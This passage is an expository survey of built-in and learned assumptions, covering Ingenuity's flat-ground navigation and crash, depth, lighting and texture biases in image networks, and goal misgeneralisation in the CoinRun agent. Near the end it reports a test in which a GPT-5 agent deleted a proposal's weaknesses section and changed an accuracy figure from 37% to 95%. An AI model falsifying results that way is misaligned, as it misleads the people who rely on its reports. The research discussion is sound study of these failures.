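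The motion sensors can sometimes show which version of the scene is correct, because speeding up takes a greater acceleration in the larger one. At a steady speed, however, the acceleration is zero in both versions. A constant acceleration doesn't help either, because accelerometers have a small constant error of unknown size, and the program can't tell that error from the difference between the two versions. Delaune, Bayard and Brockers (2021), in *Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry*, describe this as the main reason for giving Ingenuity an altimeter. A helicopter could instead keep changing its acceleration, but steady flight is the most efficient way to travel.

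The altimeter measures the distance to one spot on the ground. The tracked points are elsewhere, so the program can calculate their distance from this measurement only if it also has information about the shape of the ground in between. Ingenuity's designers assumed that the ground was flat and level. One height then applies to the whole picture, and the program can calculate the speed as v = ωh. According to Delaune and colleagues, this assumption kept the number of quantities the program had to estimate to 21, but most robots could not be restricted to such ground.

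The restriction was reasonable for the first flights. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Ingenuity Helicopter* reports that the ground under the first four varied in height by about 10% of the flight height. At a flight height of 10 metres, that is one metre, and points on ground one metre higher than assumed move across the camera's view 11% faster than expected.

Ground that is higher on one side causes a worse error than ground that is higher everywhere. Suppose the helicopter flies straight at 5 metres per second, with the ground 9 metres below on its left and 11 metres below on its right. Points on the left then appear to move backwards at about 0.56 radians per second, and those on the right at 0.45. On flat ground, only a turn to the right could produce that difference. The program therefore mistakes the difference for a right turn and steers left to correct it, which takes the helicopter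 off course.

### Preparing for Flight 9

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had designed Ingenuity for five test flights. Slides from a JPL seminar give the design limits for a flight as 300 metres, 90 seconds and a height of 5 metres. Flight 9, in July 2021, was to cover 625 metres at 5 metres per second across Séítah, a region of sandy ripples that the Perseverance rover would have had difficulty crossing. The route dipped into an eroded crater, continued down over undulating ground and climbed to a plain. On earlier flights, the team had avoided flying over any craters.

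NASA's *We're Going Big for Flight 9* (2021), published before the flight, attributes the risk to the flat-ground assumption. It predicts that the helicopter's height might oscillate by a few metres, which would not matter because it would fly well above the ground. Heading errors were more serious, since they could add up and make the helicopter land many metres to one side of the target.

The earlier a heading error occurs, the more it shifts the landing point, because the helicopter carries the error for the rest of the flight. An error of 4 degrees shifts the landing point by about 42 metres if 600 metres remain, and by about 7 metres if 100 remain. After simulating the flight, the team planned for Ingenuity to fly more slowly as it entered the crater, which came near the start. They also adjusted navigation settings that they had never needed to change before, and chose a landing area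 with a radius of 50 metres, much larger than on earlier flights.

Ingenuity completed the flight in 2 minutes and 46 seconds. NASA's *Flight 9 Was a Nail-Biter, but Ingenuity Came Through With Flying Colors* reports that it landed about 47 metres from the centre of the landing area. That was only about 3 metres inside the edge. A constant heading error of a little over 4 degrees on a straight course would account for the entire miss. We can't tell from one flight how much the slower speed or the new settings helped, but the large landing area clearly did, since Ingenuity would have landed outside one with a radius of 40 metres.

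The team could not remove the assumption before Flight 9, because it was part of the program's design. They changed the program sixteen months later. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* (2022) describes a software update that used elevation maps of the crater floor to separate changes in the terrain from movements of the helicopter. The first test was an 18-second hop to a height of 5 metres. More accurate navigation let the pilots aim for smaller landing areas. The updated program assumed that the ground had the shape shown on the map, instead of assuming that it was flat. This is a much better approximation in hilly terrain, but it depends on having an accurate map and knowing roughly where on it the helicopter is.

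### The last flight

The maps did not help with the other condition, that the ground has enough visible detail to track. On 22 December 2023, during Flight 70, Ingenuity crossed the widest stretch of relatively featureless sand it had flown over, according to JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024). Travis Brown, the helicopter's chief engineer, later said that the navigation system was starting to struggle, though still within the range of earlier flights. According to SpaceNews, which reported his remarks, Flight 71 ended in an emergency landing with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what the designers had allowed for. The helicopter did not appear to be damaged.

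Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems and photograph the area. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds the navigation system could not find enough points to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped transmitting.

Without tracked points, a program has to estimate speed by adding up motion-sensor readings, and small errors accumulate. If its estimate of the helicopter's tilt were off by 1.5 degrees, it would count part of Mars's gravity as a sideways acceleration of about 0.1 metres per second squared. After ten seconds, its estimate of sideways speed would be wrong by about 1 metre per second, twice the speed the landing gear was built for.

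JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes what investigators think most likely happened. The navigation errors left the helicopter moving sideways fast at touchdown, and it hit the slope of a sand ripple hard enough to pitch and roll. The sudden change of angle overloaded the spinning blades, and all four broke about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so badly that the rest of one blade tore off, and it drew so much power that the helicopter lost communication.

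The investigators are more confident about the cause than about the order of events. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said several scenarios fitted the data and named steep slopes as a possible contributing factor. Fatigue or unnoticed damage from Flight 71 could also have made the blades break just before landing instead of just after. The team first thought the blades had struck the ground, but later abandoned that explanation because all four had broken in a similar way at a weak point.

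By then Ingenuity had made 72 flights over almost three years, while the plan had been for up to five in 30 days. Its assumption about the ground suited a small test site, but the helicopter was able to fly far beyond that site, partly because the team knew about the assumption and chose routes to fit it.

### What a written assumption allows

The need for flat ground and the need for visible detail were both known before launch. The team managed the first for years, but a lack of visible detail ended the mission, partly because the two problems caused different errors. Hills mainly caused errors in heading and position, which a large enough landing area could absorb. Losing tracked points caused an error in speed at landing, and a fast sideways touchdown is unsafe however large the landing area is. The team could plan Flight 9 in simulation and choose where to land. It had fewer choices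 after the emergency landing, because Ingenuity was already standing among the ripples and any further flight had to begin there.

Writing an assumption down helps most when someone can check in advance whether it holds and has an alternative if it doesn't. Horswill's list lets a reader predict trouble on a shiny floor before sending a robot there. Lorigo also learned from it which part of Polly's method she had to replace for gravel and which she could keep. An image network can also learn to use height in the picture as a distance cue, but it comes without such a list.

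The list also includes only the conditions its author knows about. Lorigo's conditions covered the carpeted bench exactly, but she learned from outdoor tests that scattered leaves could be too large for her windows. An hour in a new place can help a designer more than rereading the specification, because it may reveal a condition that nobody thought to write down.

Later designs still assume flat ground, but over a smaller area. Delaune and colleagues connect the tracked points into triangles and assume only that the ground is flat within the triangle the laser hits. With three tracked points, this is the same as assuming the whole scene is flat. With more points, the triangles become smaller and the assumption matters less. The team tested the method on recordings from an outdoor flight over buildings and streets, and indoors under deliberately difficult conditions.

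Their program also compares each laser reading with the distance calculated from the corners of the triangle, and discards readings that differ by more than the known uncertainty. A reading from the bottom of a narrow hole between three tracked points might fail this test. The imagined robot on the obstacle course could not make this check, because it has only a picture. But the corners of the triangles must be visible points, so this method would also have trouble over smooth sand. The investigators of Ingenuity's crash therefore recommended better navigation over ground with few features.

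Walking robots need a different assumption about the ground. Many estimate their speed from the movement of their leg joints, assuming that a foot bearing weight stays still. When the foot slips on ice or loose gravel, the calculation counts the slip as movement of the body. Engineers can reduce the error by combining the leg measurements with data from motion sensors or a camera, though the camera helps only if it has something to track.

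## Image networks that pick up assumptions from their training pictures

Horswill could list Polly's assumptions because he had built them in, but the developers of an image network usually have no such list. They choose a design with millions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes the numbers until the network's answers fit a collection of pictures. Many settings of these numbers fit about equally well. The network's final setting, and therefore its assumptions about new pictures, depends on its architecture, the training pictures, the training procedure and the random numbers it starts from.

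Assumptions in a network's architecture are the easiest to find because they are part of the design. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can compare any two of them from the start. According to the blog post *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, transformers therefore lack the convolutional network's built-in bias towards local structure. To find assumptions that come from the pictures or the training, researchers have to change one or the other and see how the network's answers change.

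### A lighting assumption learned from examples

Most programs for shape from shading return a single surface, so their output doesn't show how close they came to returning a different one. *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion* (Han, Zickler and Nishino, 2024) describes a network that can produce several surfaces from the same picture. It is a diffusion model, a type of network that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. Here the noise is a random field of surface directions, and the shading in the picture guides each step. Each run starts from different noise and may end at a different surface, so researchers can run the network many times and count how often it produces each one.

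The network works on squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and any square could come out as part of a bulge or a hollow. While removing the noise, the program penalises sudden changes of curvature where two squares meet. It also calculates which light direction would best explain each square's brightness, given the square's current relief. It sorts these directions into two groups and makes the smaller group agree with the larger by reversing every slope in its squares, which is the same reversal that turns a bump into a pit in the shading equation. The program then adds some noise back and resumes removing it, which lets it repair the joins.

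Suppose a picture shows four discs, one shaded the opposite way to the other three. If each disc could independently be a bump or a hollow, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With the lighting step, the network's answers concentrate on two of these, either one bump and three hollows or one hollow and three bumps. The step requires one dominant light but does not favour any direction for it.

Any preference between the two answers therefore has to come from training. Han and colleagues used about 8,000 computer-generated images of 400 everyday objects. Most of the surfaces in them bulge outwards, so the team added copies of the interior squares with the relief reversed. Without the reversed copies, the network's answers to a picture of four circles were much further from an even split (a distance score of 33.8, compared with 12.6). But this version was more accurate on six of seven photographed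 objects. On a model frog, its typical error in surface direction was 16 degrees instead of 21. The network had learned a preference for bulges from its examples, and that preference helped with similar objects.

To test lighting separately, they trained two networks on the same shapes, without reversed copies. In one training set, light from above and from below was equally common, while in the other, 80% of the images were lit from above. Each network then produced 50 surfaces for a picture that shows a hollow if the light is above and a bulge if it is below. The first network gave a balanced mix of the two, and the second gave hollows more often.

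Han and colleagues plot these answers as points and give no percentage. If a learner copied the training frequencies exactly and otherwise treated the two reliefs as equally likely, about 40 of its 50 answers would be hollows. Only the lighting of the training images differed between the two networks, so it very probably caused this soft bias, but one pair of networks and one test picture can't establish the size of the effect.

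The training pictures also affect which answers a network produces. Xiong and colleagues proved that a shaded quadratic patch generally has four solutions when the light is unknown. A network trained on everyday objects gave scattered answers for such patches. When Han and colleagues retrained it on random smooth surfaces, which contain far more nearly quadratic patches, its answers clustered around the four solutions.

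They also tested larger networks that had not been trained for research on lighting. Marigold, which estimates depth, and Wonder3D, which reconstructs objects, are both based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They tended to interpret ambiguous pictures as if the light came from above. Depth Anything, a depth network trained on 62 million images, interpreted some of the same pictures as bulges. For a picture of cobbles lit from below, Marigold and Wonder3D produced hollows, as did Barron and Malik's program, whose lighting prior is stated separately. Depth Anything correctly produced bumps, but this doesn't show that it inferred the light's direction, since a preference for bulging shapes would give the same result. For two satellite pictures of Martian craters, each of the three larger networks gave only one of the two possible reliefs, while the patch-based network gave both.

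### Writing the light direction down

Some programs state their assumptions about light in a form people can read. *Meta-Interpretive Learning from Noisy Images* (Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, 2018) describes Logical Vision, a system that learns short logical rules from pictures. It uses general rules about how light reflects to infer where the light source is in telescope and microscope images. The same rules let it recognise that a crater could be convex or concave, depending on the light.

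In such a program, "the light comes from above" is one premise among others. If an engineer replaces it with "the light comes from below", the conclusion about every shaded patch reverses without any retraining. The network trained on 80% overhead light has no single line to edit, so someone would have to train it again on other pictures or find and change the numbers responsible for its preference. The logical approach also has a drawback, because a person has to supply much of the vocabulary, including the idea of a light source. As with "grue", the choice of vocabulary already makes some rules easier to express than others.

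### Recent tests with craters, shadows and illusions

Lunar pictures provide a practical test of single-image depth. *LuMon* (2026), a set of such tests, found that craters were the hardest terrain. A version of Depth Anything V2 with extra training on lunar scenes scored 0.87 on the standard measure of how many points have roughly the right depth, and the next best network scored 0.45. The score falls whether a network makes a crater too shallow or mistakes it for a hill, so the figures do not isolate the assumption about light. *Geometric Foundation Model Distillation for Efficient Lunar 3D Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a network recovered a crater as hollow under three different lightings, but the network had two views of the crater instead of one.

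Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have trouble reasoning about light even when they can detect its effects. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested 21 of them on cast shadows. The best model correctly identified whether a visible shadow fell to the left or right 92.4% of the time, compared with 97.6% for people. On questions that required inference, the models scored near chance. Only one model did better than chance at judging whether a shadow was valid, with a score of 63%.

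These models have also been trained on descriptions of famous illusions, so a humanlike answer may come from recognising the figure rather than from assumptions learned from pictures. Watanabe (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*. He drew 300 new images of 25 illusions, none of them a shaded bump or pit, and showed them to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some images reversed the misleading parts, and others left them out.

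One of the illusions, the checker shadow, concerns light. Two squares are the same grey, but people see the one in shadow as lighter. When Sonnet named one square as lighter, it almost always named the one people do, and its answer switched sides when the shadow did. On several other figures, the models gave the illusion answer for the control images too. They reported movement in at least 94% of answers about two patterns from which Watanabe had removed the cause of the apparent movement. The checker-shadow result has two possible explanations. The model may process shadows somewhat as people do, or it may have learned how people describe such pictures, and Watanabe says he can't tell which from his data. A test with shaded discs would need similar controls, because a model may have learned from text that "light comes from above".

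### Distance from where an object meets the road

A network that estimates distance from one picture has the same difficulty as Polly. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, examined four networks that other researchers had trained on KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. The networks could have used the size of familiar objects. If H is an object's real height, h its height in the picture and f the camera's focal length, then

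$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

This works only if the network recognises the object and has learned its usual size. The network could instead use the point where the object meets the ground, as Polly did. That works for any kind of object but assumes a flat road and a known camera height and tilt.

Van Dijk and de Croon cut cars and other objects out of some pictures and pasted them into free spaces in others. They then simulated moving each object step by step to as much as three times its original distance, by changing its size, its position in the picture, or both. When both changed, as in a real move, the networks' estimates changed as expected, although one network's were too large. This suggests that the pasting itself had not disrupted the estimates. When only the position changed, the estimates were somewhat too high or too low but still changed with the distance. When only the size changed,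 all four networks' estimates stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size, as long as its wheels touched the road at the same point.

The four networks had learned in different ways, one from pairs of cameras and another from video, so the training method doesn't explain the preference. The street scenes might explain it, because the camera was fixed to the car at one height and the roads were mostly flat. This made the position where an object touched the ground a reliable cue throughout training.

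The experimenters then imitated a tilted camera by moving the crop up or down by as much as 30 pixels, equivalent to a tilt of two to three degrees. MonoDepth, the network they studied most closely, registered about 71% of the shift in the horizon, and the other three also underestimated it. The networks underestimated sideways tilt as well. In an invented example, a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels is 1.6 metres above the road, and a car 30 metres away meets the road 37 rows below the horizon. If the horizon moves by 30 rows and the network registers only 21, it misjudges the car's position relative to the horizon by 9 rows. The formula then gives a distance of about 24 or 39 metres, depending on the direction of the tilt.

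When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, MonoDepth missed both and treated them as flat road. After they added a dark shadow underneath, the network detected both, though it cut the fridge off at the join between its two doors. Cars in the training pictures nearly always have dark shadows beneath them, and the network evidently relied on that edge. A car's bottom and side edges alone produced an almost complete car in the depth estimate, and the network also detected a plain black triangle on the road as an obstacle.

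Polly braked for strong shadows. MonoDepth could make the opposite error and treat an obstacle as road if the shadow was missing, which is more dangerous for a car. Horswill deliberately chose the direction of Polly's errors, but nobody chose the direction of MonoDepth's.

### Do later depth networks behave alike?

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats these experiments with DPT, a network that includes a transformer. DPT still used the ground contact but depended on it less, and the size of a known object made its estimates more accurate. It handled camera tilt better and detected the fridge even without a shadow. But before training on KITTI, DPT had trained on a larger collection of pictures from many different cameras. According to the blog post, this could explain the improvement as well as the architecture does.

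Training on more varied pictures does not remove every assumption, because people nearly always hold a camera level. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how rotating a picture affects a network's estimates of distance. The figures are average errors as a percentage of the true distance, over five collections of test pictures.

| Network | Level pictures | Rotated up to 15° | Up to 45° | Up to 90° |
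|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 13.0 | 14.6 | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| Depth Anything V2 | 9.6 | 10.9 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Tang and colleagues' baseline | 10.0 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Baseline, trained on rotated pictures | 10.4 | 11.1 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Baseline, with extra tasks | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 10.6 |

Training on pictures rotated by random amounts reduced the errors on tilted pictures but slightly increased them on level ones. The last row shows the results of a different remedy, in which the network was also trained to predict properties that stay the same when the picture turns, such as whether one object partly hides another. This favoured cues that do not depend on which way is up, and it did not increase the errors on level pictures.

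*CHARM3R* (2025) shows that when a car's camera is mounted higher or lower than in training, a network's direct depth estimates and those based on where objects touch the ground err in opposite directions. It averages the two so that the errors partly cancel.

Vision-language models make a similar assumption. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked eleven of them which of two objects was closer. In computer-generated scenes, the model Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4% of the time when the closer object was lower in the picture and larger, as is usual. Its accuracy fell to 42.8% when the closer object was higher and to 50.2% when it looked smaller. Another model's accuracy in the same scenes fell from 98.6% to 7.4% when vertical position was misleading. The conflicts were milder in real photographs, where Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell only from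 89.2% to 75.0% when vertical position was misleading.

Unlike the four street-scene networks, these models responded to size, but position had the stronger effect in eight of the eleven. This may be because position was the more reliable cue to distance in the photographs. When two objects were at clearly different heights in the picture, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of cases, whereas when they clearly differed in apparent size, the larger one was closer in only 58.1%. A learner that weighted the cues in proportion to their reliability would also favour position, although Zou and Marttinen point out that this match does not establish the cause.

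The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from a network's internal numbers. On the scenes where Qwen3-VL-8B was right 42.8% of the time, a probe could recover the correct order of the objects 99% of the time. Strengthening this signal inside the model raised its accuracy to 71.4%. So the model fell back on position because the better information it contained had too little influence on its answers. Several other models improved by as much or more when position was misleading, but InternVL3-38B and the smaller of two Gemma models improved by no more than eight percentage points. On real photographs, strengthening the signal made both Gemma models worse.

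### Shape or texture?

The best-known claim about a learned preference concerns texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They used a program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface of a clock. People mostly named the shape, and the networks mostly named the texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score:

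$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

N<sub>shape</sub> is the number of pictures the network classifies as the object that supplied the shape, and N<sub>texture</sub> is the number it classifies as the object that supplied the texture. The score leaves out all other answers. A network with 40 shape answers and 40 texture answers out of 100 pictures therefore scores 0.5, and so does one with 4 of each and 92 other answers.

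The mixed pictures also have flaws. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" often includes pieces of outline and colour, and covers the background as well as the object. The texture therefore takes up much more of the picture than the shape does. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the networks' shape scores, although neither the networks nor the shapes had changed.

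Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the object's overall shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also broke up the object's parts. They smoothed away fine detail to reduce texture and used greyscale to remove colour. Twenty people did the same task, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

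| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, lost far more accuracy when parts of the image were shuffled than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Their title slightly overstates the results in their table, because ResNet50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced while people lost almost none, so the network depended on texture more than people did.

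The two ResNet50 rows show the effect of the training procedure, since the architecture is the same. A modern procedure with longer training and more varied alterations of the pictures raised the figure for disrupted local shape from 28% to 62%. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work by Katherine Hermann and colleagues, who also found that training goals and altered pictures affected texture preference more than architecture did. Architecture may still contribute, since EfficientNet kept a strong dependence on local shape. The results for CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, were closest to those for people.

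The features a network relies on also depend on the subject of its training pictures. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture, using the same basic procedure, on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, which often carries diagnostic information in pictures of skin or stained tissue. Those for aerial images relied more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates differ more in pattern than in outline. A preference for texture may be appropriate in a network that identifies land use, even if it looks like a defect in one that identifies animals.

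Removing information from pictures is an imperfect test, because smoothing leaves some texture behind and shuffling creates false edges between the pieces. Some modern training methods blank out parts of the pictures, so a network's resistance to shuffling may partly reflect practice with similar damage. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also chose most of the test photographs from those that a ResNet50 classified most confidently, which may favour some networks over others.

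The two kinds of test also measure different things. Tests with mixed pictures measure which cue a network follows when two conflict, which seldom happens in ordinary photographs. Removing a cue tests how much the network needs it, and a network could follow texture in every conflict yet still recognise nearly everything without it. Neither kind of test shows what information the network has available, as the probes of Qwen3-VL-8B illustrate for depth.

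### Different random starts

Samuel Ritter and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that image networks prefer shape to colour, two years before Geirhos and colleagues reported a preference for texture over shape. They borrowed a test from research on how children learn words. A network is shown one object and must match it either to an object with the same shape but a different colour or to one with the same colour but a different shape. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to match by shape. A network can prefer shape to colour and still prefer texture to shape, so the two results are compatible.

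They also trained several networks with the same architecture that differed only in their random starting numbers. The networks classified ordinary pictures almost equally well, but the strength of their preference for shape varied greatly. It also rose and fell within a single network during training. Many networks could fit the training pictures while weighing shape differently, so the pictures alone did not determine the strength of the preference, and the starting numbers also affected it.

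A score from one trained network may not hold for other networks with the same architecture, even those trained on the same pictures. To attribute a preference to the data, researchers need to train several networks from different random starts under each condition and compare the difference between conditions with the spread within each. Someone who only wants to use a particular network can test just that copy, but the test needs pictures in which the cues disagree, because accuracy on ordinary pictures does not show which cue the network will then follow.

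## A game agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin

A network that learns to act can rely on the wrong cue, just as an image network can, and the cue then affects where it goes. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well game-playing programs perform on new levels. The player's character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is a single coin at the far right. There are fixed and moving obstacles in between, and touching one ends the level.

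Programs learn the game by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and training makes the ones that led to reward more likely. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained such a program, called an agent, for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. After it had learned to reach the coin reliably, the team moved the coin.

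### What the reward leaves open

During training, the agent receives a numerical reward when it reaches the coin, but no explanation of what the reward is for. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a reward for reaching the end would have come at the same moments. More levels of the same kind would not help, because the coin would be at the end of those too. The table shows three rules that fit all the training data, and two changes to the game that distinguish them.

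| Rule | Training levels | Coin moved to the middle | Coin moved, and the end wall lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Passes through the wall |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general proof that an agent trained in a setting that is ambiguous between two goals may pursue the unintended one elsewhere. Which goal it pursues depends on its inductive bias. Koch and colleagues suggest that their agent learned to go right because the actions are simple, since one direction is nearly always correct. To fetch the coin, it would have to find a small yellow object on the screen and steer towards it. They did not test this explanation directly.

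The reward was correct, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded only that. This case differs from reward misspecification, in which the designer rewards the wrong thing.

### What happened when the coin moved

In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent usually dodged the obstacles and ran past the coin to the end of the level, although it sometimes ran into the coin on the way.

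In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that only moved right and jumped at random. They suggest that the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava. Their score differs considerably from the one in the original experiment, and they attribute the difference to a different baseline.

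In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible to check more directly whether the agent was looking for it. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it had evidently been collecting coins by accident.

Koch and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through all 114 times it got there. A second part of the agent, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current screen. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no measurable difference. The critic and the part that chooses the agent's moves had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same rewards.

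Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin at a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. At 2%, the agent ran past the coin to the end about a third as often as an agent trained with no randomly placed coins, and higher percentages generally reduced the failures further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level. Their agent then fetched coins from anywhere in the test levels, including places where it had never seen one.

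### Colour, shape and keys

In another experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow object in a maze, then gave it a choice between an object of the same colour and one of the same shape. It almost always chose the one with the same colour. The objects appeared in random places, so location could not explain this preference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated the preference in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. An image stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by its red content or its green content. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting numbers and the training mazes. Most of them preferred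 a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. In a version with black backgrounds, an agent's preference between a red and a green line accounted for just over half of the variation in its preference between the gem and the red line. Testing only one agent would have given a misleading picture of the training method, as with the image networks that differed only in their random starts.

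In a third game, the agent could learn to pursue a means instead of the end. It collected keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Koch and colleagues then reversed the proportions. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of them useless, before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

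### Losing a skill and keeping it

The CoinRun agent could still run and dodge, but it used those skills to go to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, as distinct from a loss of skill, such as when a robot gets stuck in a new building. Koch and colleagues first called goal misgeneralisation an "objective robustness failure" and adopted the newer name in a later version of their paper.

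Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, often by following a partner that knew the order. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed the partner round the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Because it was still good at following, it scored far worse than an agent moving at random, even though the penalties were part of the information it received.

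The later version of Koch and colleagues' paper includes a way to calculate how likely it is that something moving across a grid was aiming for some square, rather than reacting in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. The probability was above 0.99 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The researchers constructed these paths to represent clear cases, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

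### Whether "goal" is the right word

A sceptic could object that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right that was rewarded in training. The permeable wall supports this objection, because an agent trying to reach the end would have had no reason to keep going.

Koch and colleagues reply that they use "goal" in the sense of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, where a system has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does. Shah and colleagues likewise say that a system can have a goal, by their definition, without representing it internally or desiring it. In this sense a flexible habit can count as a goal. We can correctly predict the agent's path through levels it has never seen by assuming that it will get as far right as it can, whereas a fixed sequence of button presses would soon hit an obstacle. This justifies the word "goal",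 but only in this limited sense. The experiments don't show that the agent plans, or that it would look for another route if someone blocked the usual one.

The experiment has become a standard illustration of a larger risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI system could acquire goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that no known example comes close to the failure that a catastrophe would require, and that many of the examples depend on very simple systems. It points out that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests.

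The point about simple systems is fair. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it. In a test described in *Just Do It!?* (2025), an agent running on GPT-5 received an ambiguous instruction to make sure a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed an accuracy figure from 37% to 95%. The cause may differ from the one in CoinRun, but this agent was far more capable and still resolved an ambiguity badly.

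### Choosing training levels by regret

Adding varied levels works if the designer knows what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a method that searches for the informative levels automatically. It uses regret, the difference between the best reward possible in a level and the reward the agent gets:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible reward} - \text{agent's reward}$$

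Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, so it does little to change this behaviour. A program that selects levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward earned, would concentrate on the other 1%, where the mouse's regret can be as high as 1. The mouse can then improve only by learning to find the cheese.

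Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still come close to the best possible average reward if the informative levels are rare enough. They also proved that this can't happen to an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible, as long as the new levels are among those the selecting program can choose.

The results in practice were good but less complete. In the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The most advanced version worked in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. But that version calculated the best possible reward exactly, which would rarely be possible outside a small maze. A more realistic version used the best score so far as an estimate. In a game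 with keys and chests, it did worse than ordinary training, because the agent seldom reached a high score by chance in levels with few chests.

The team did not test the method on CoinRun, where the original training set contained no level with the coin elsewhere, so a program that only selects from existing levels would find no informative ones. In the mazes, a program that could edit levels and move the cheese could solve the problem even if no existing level had the cheese elsewhere. But someone who writes such an editor has already recognised that the cheese might move. The method also assumes that the reward remains correct in the unusual levels.

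### Asking a person or another agent

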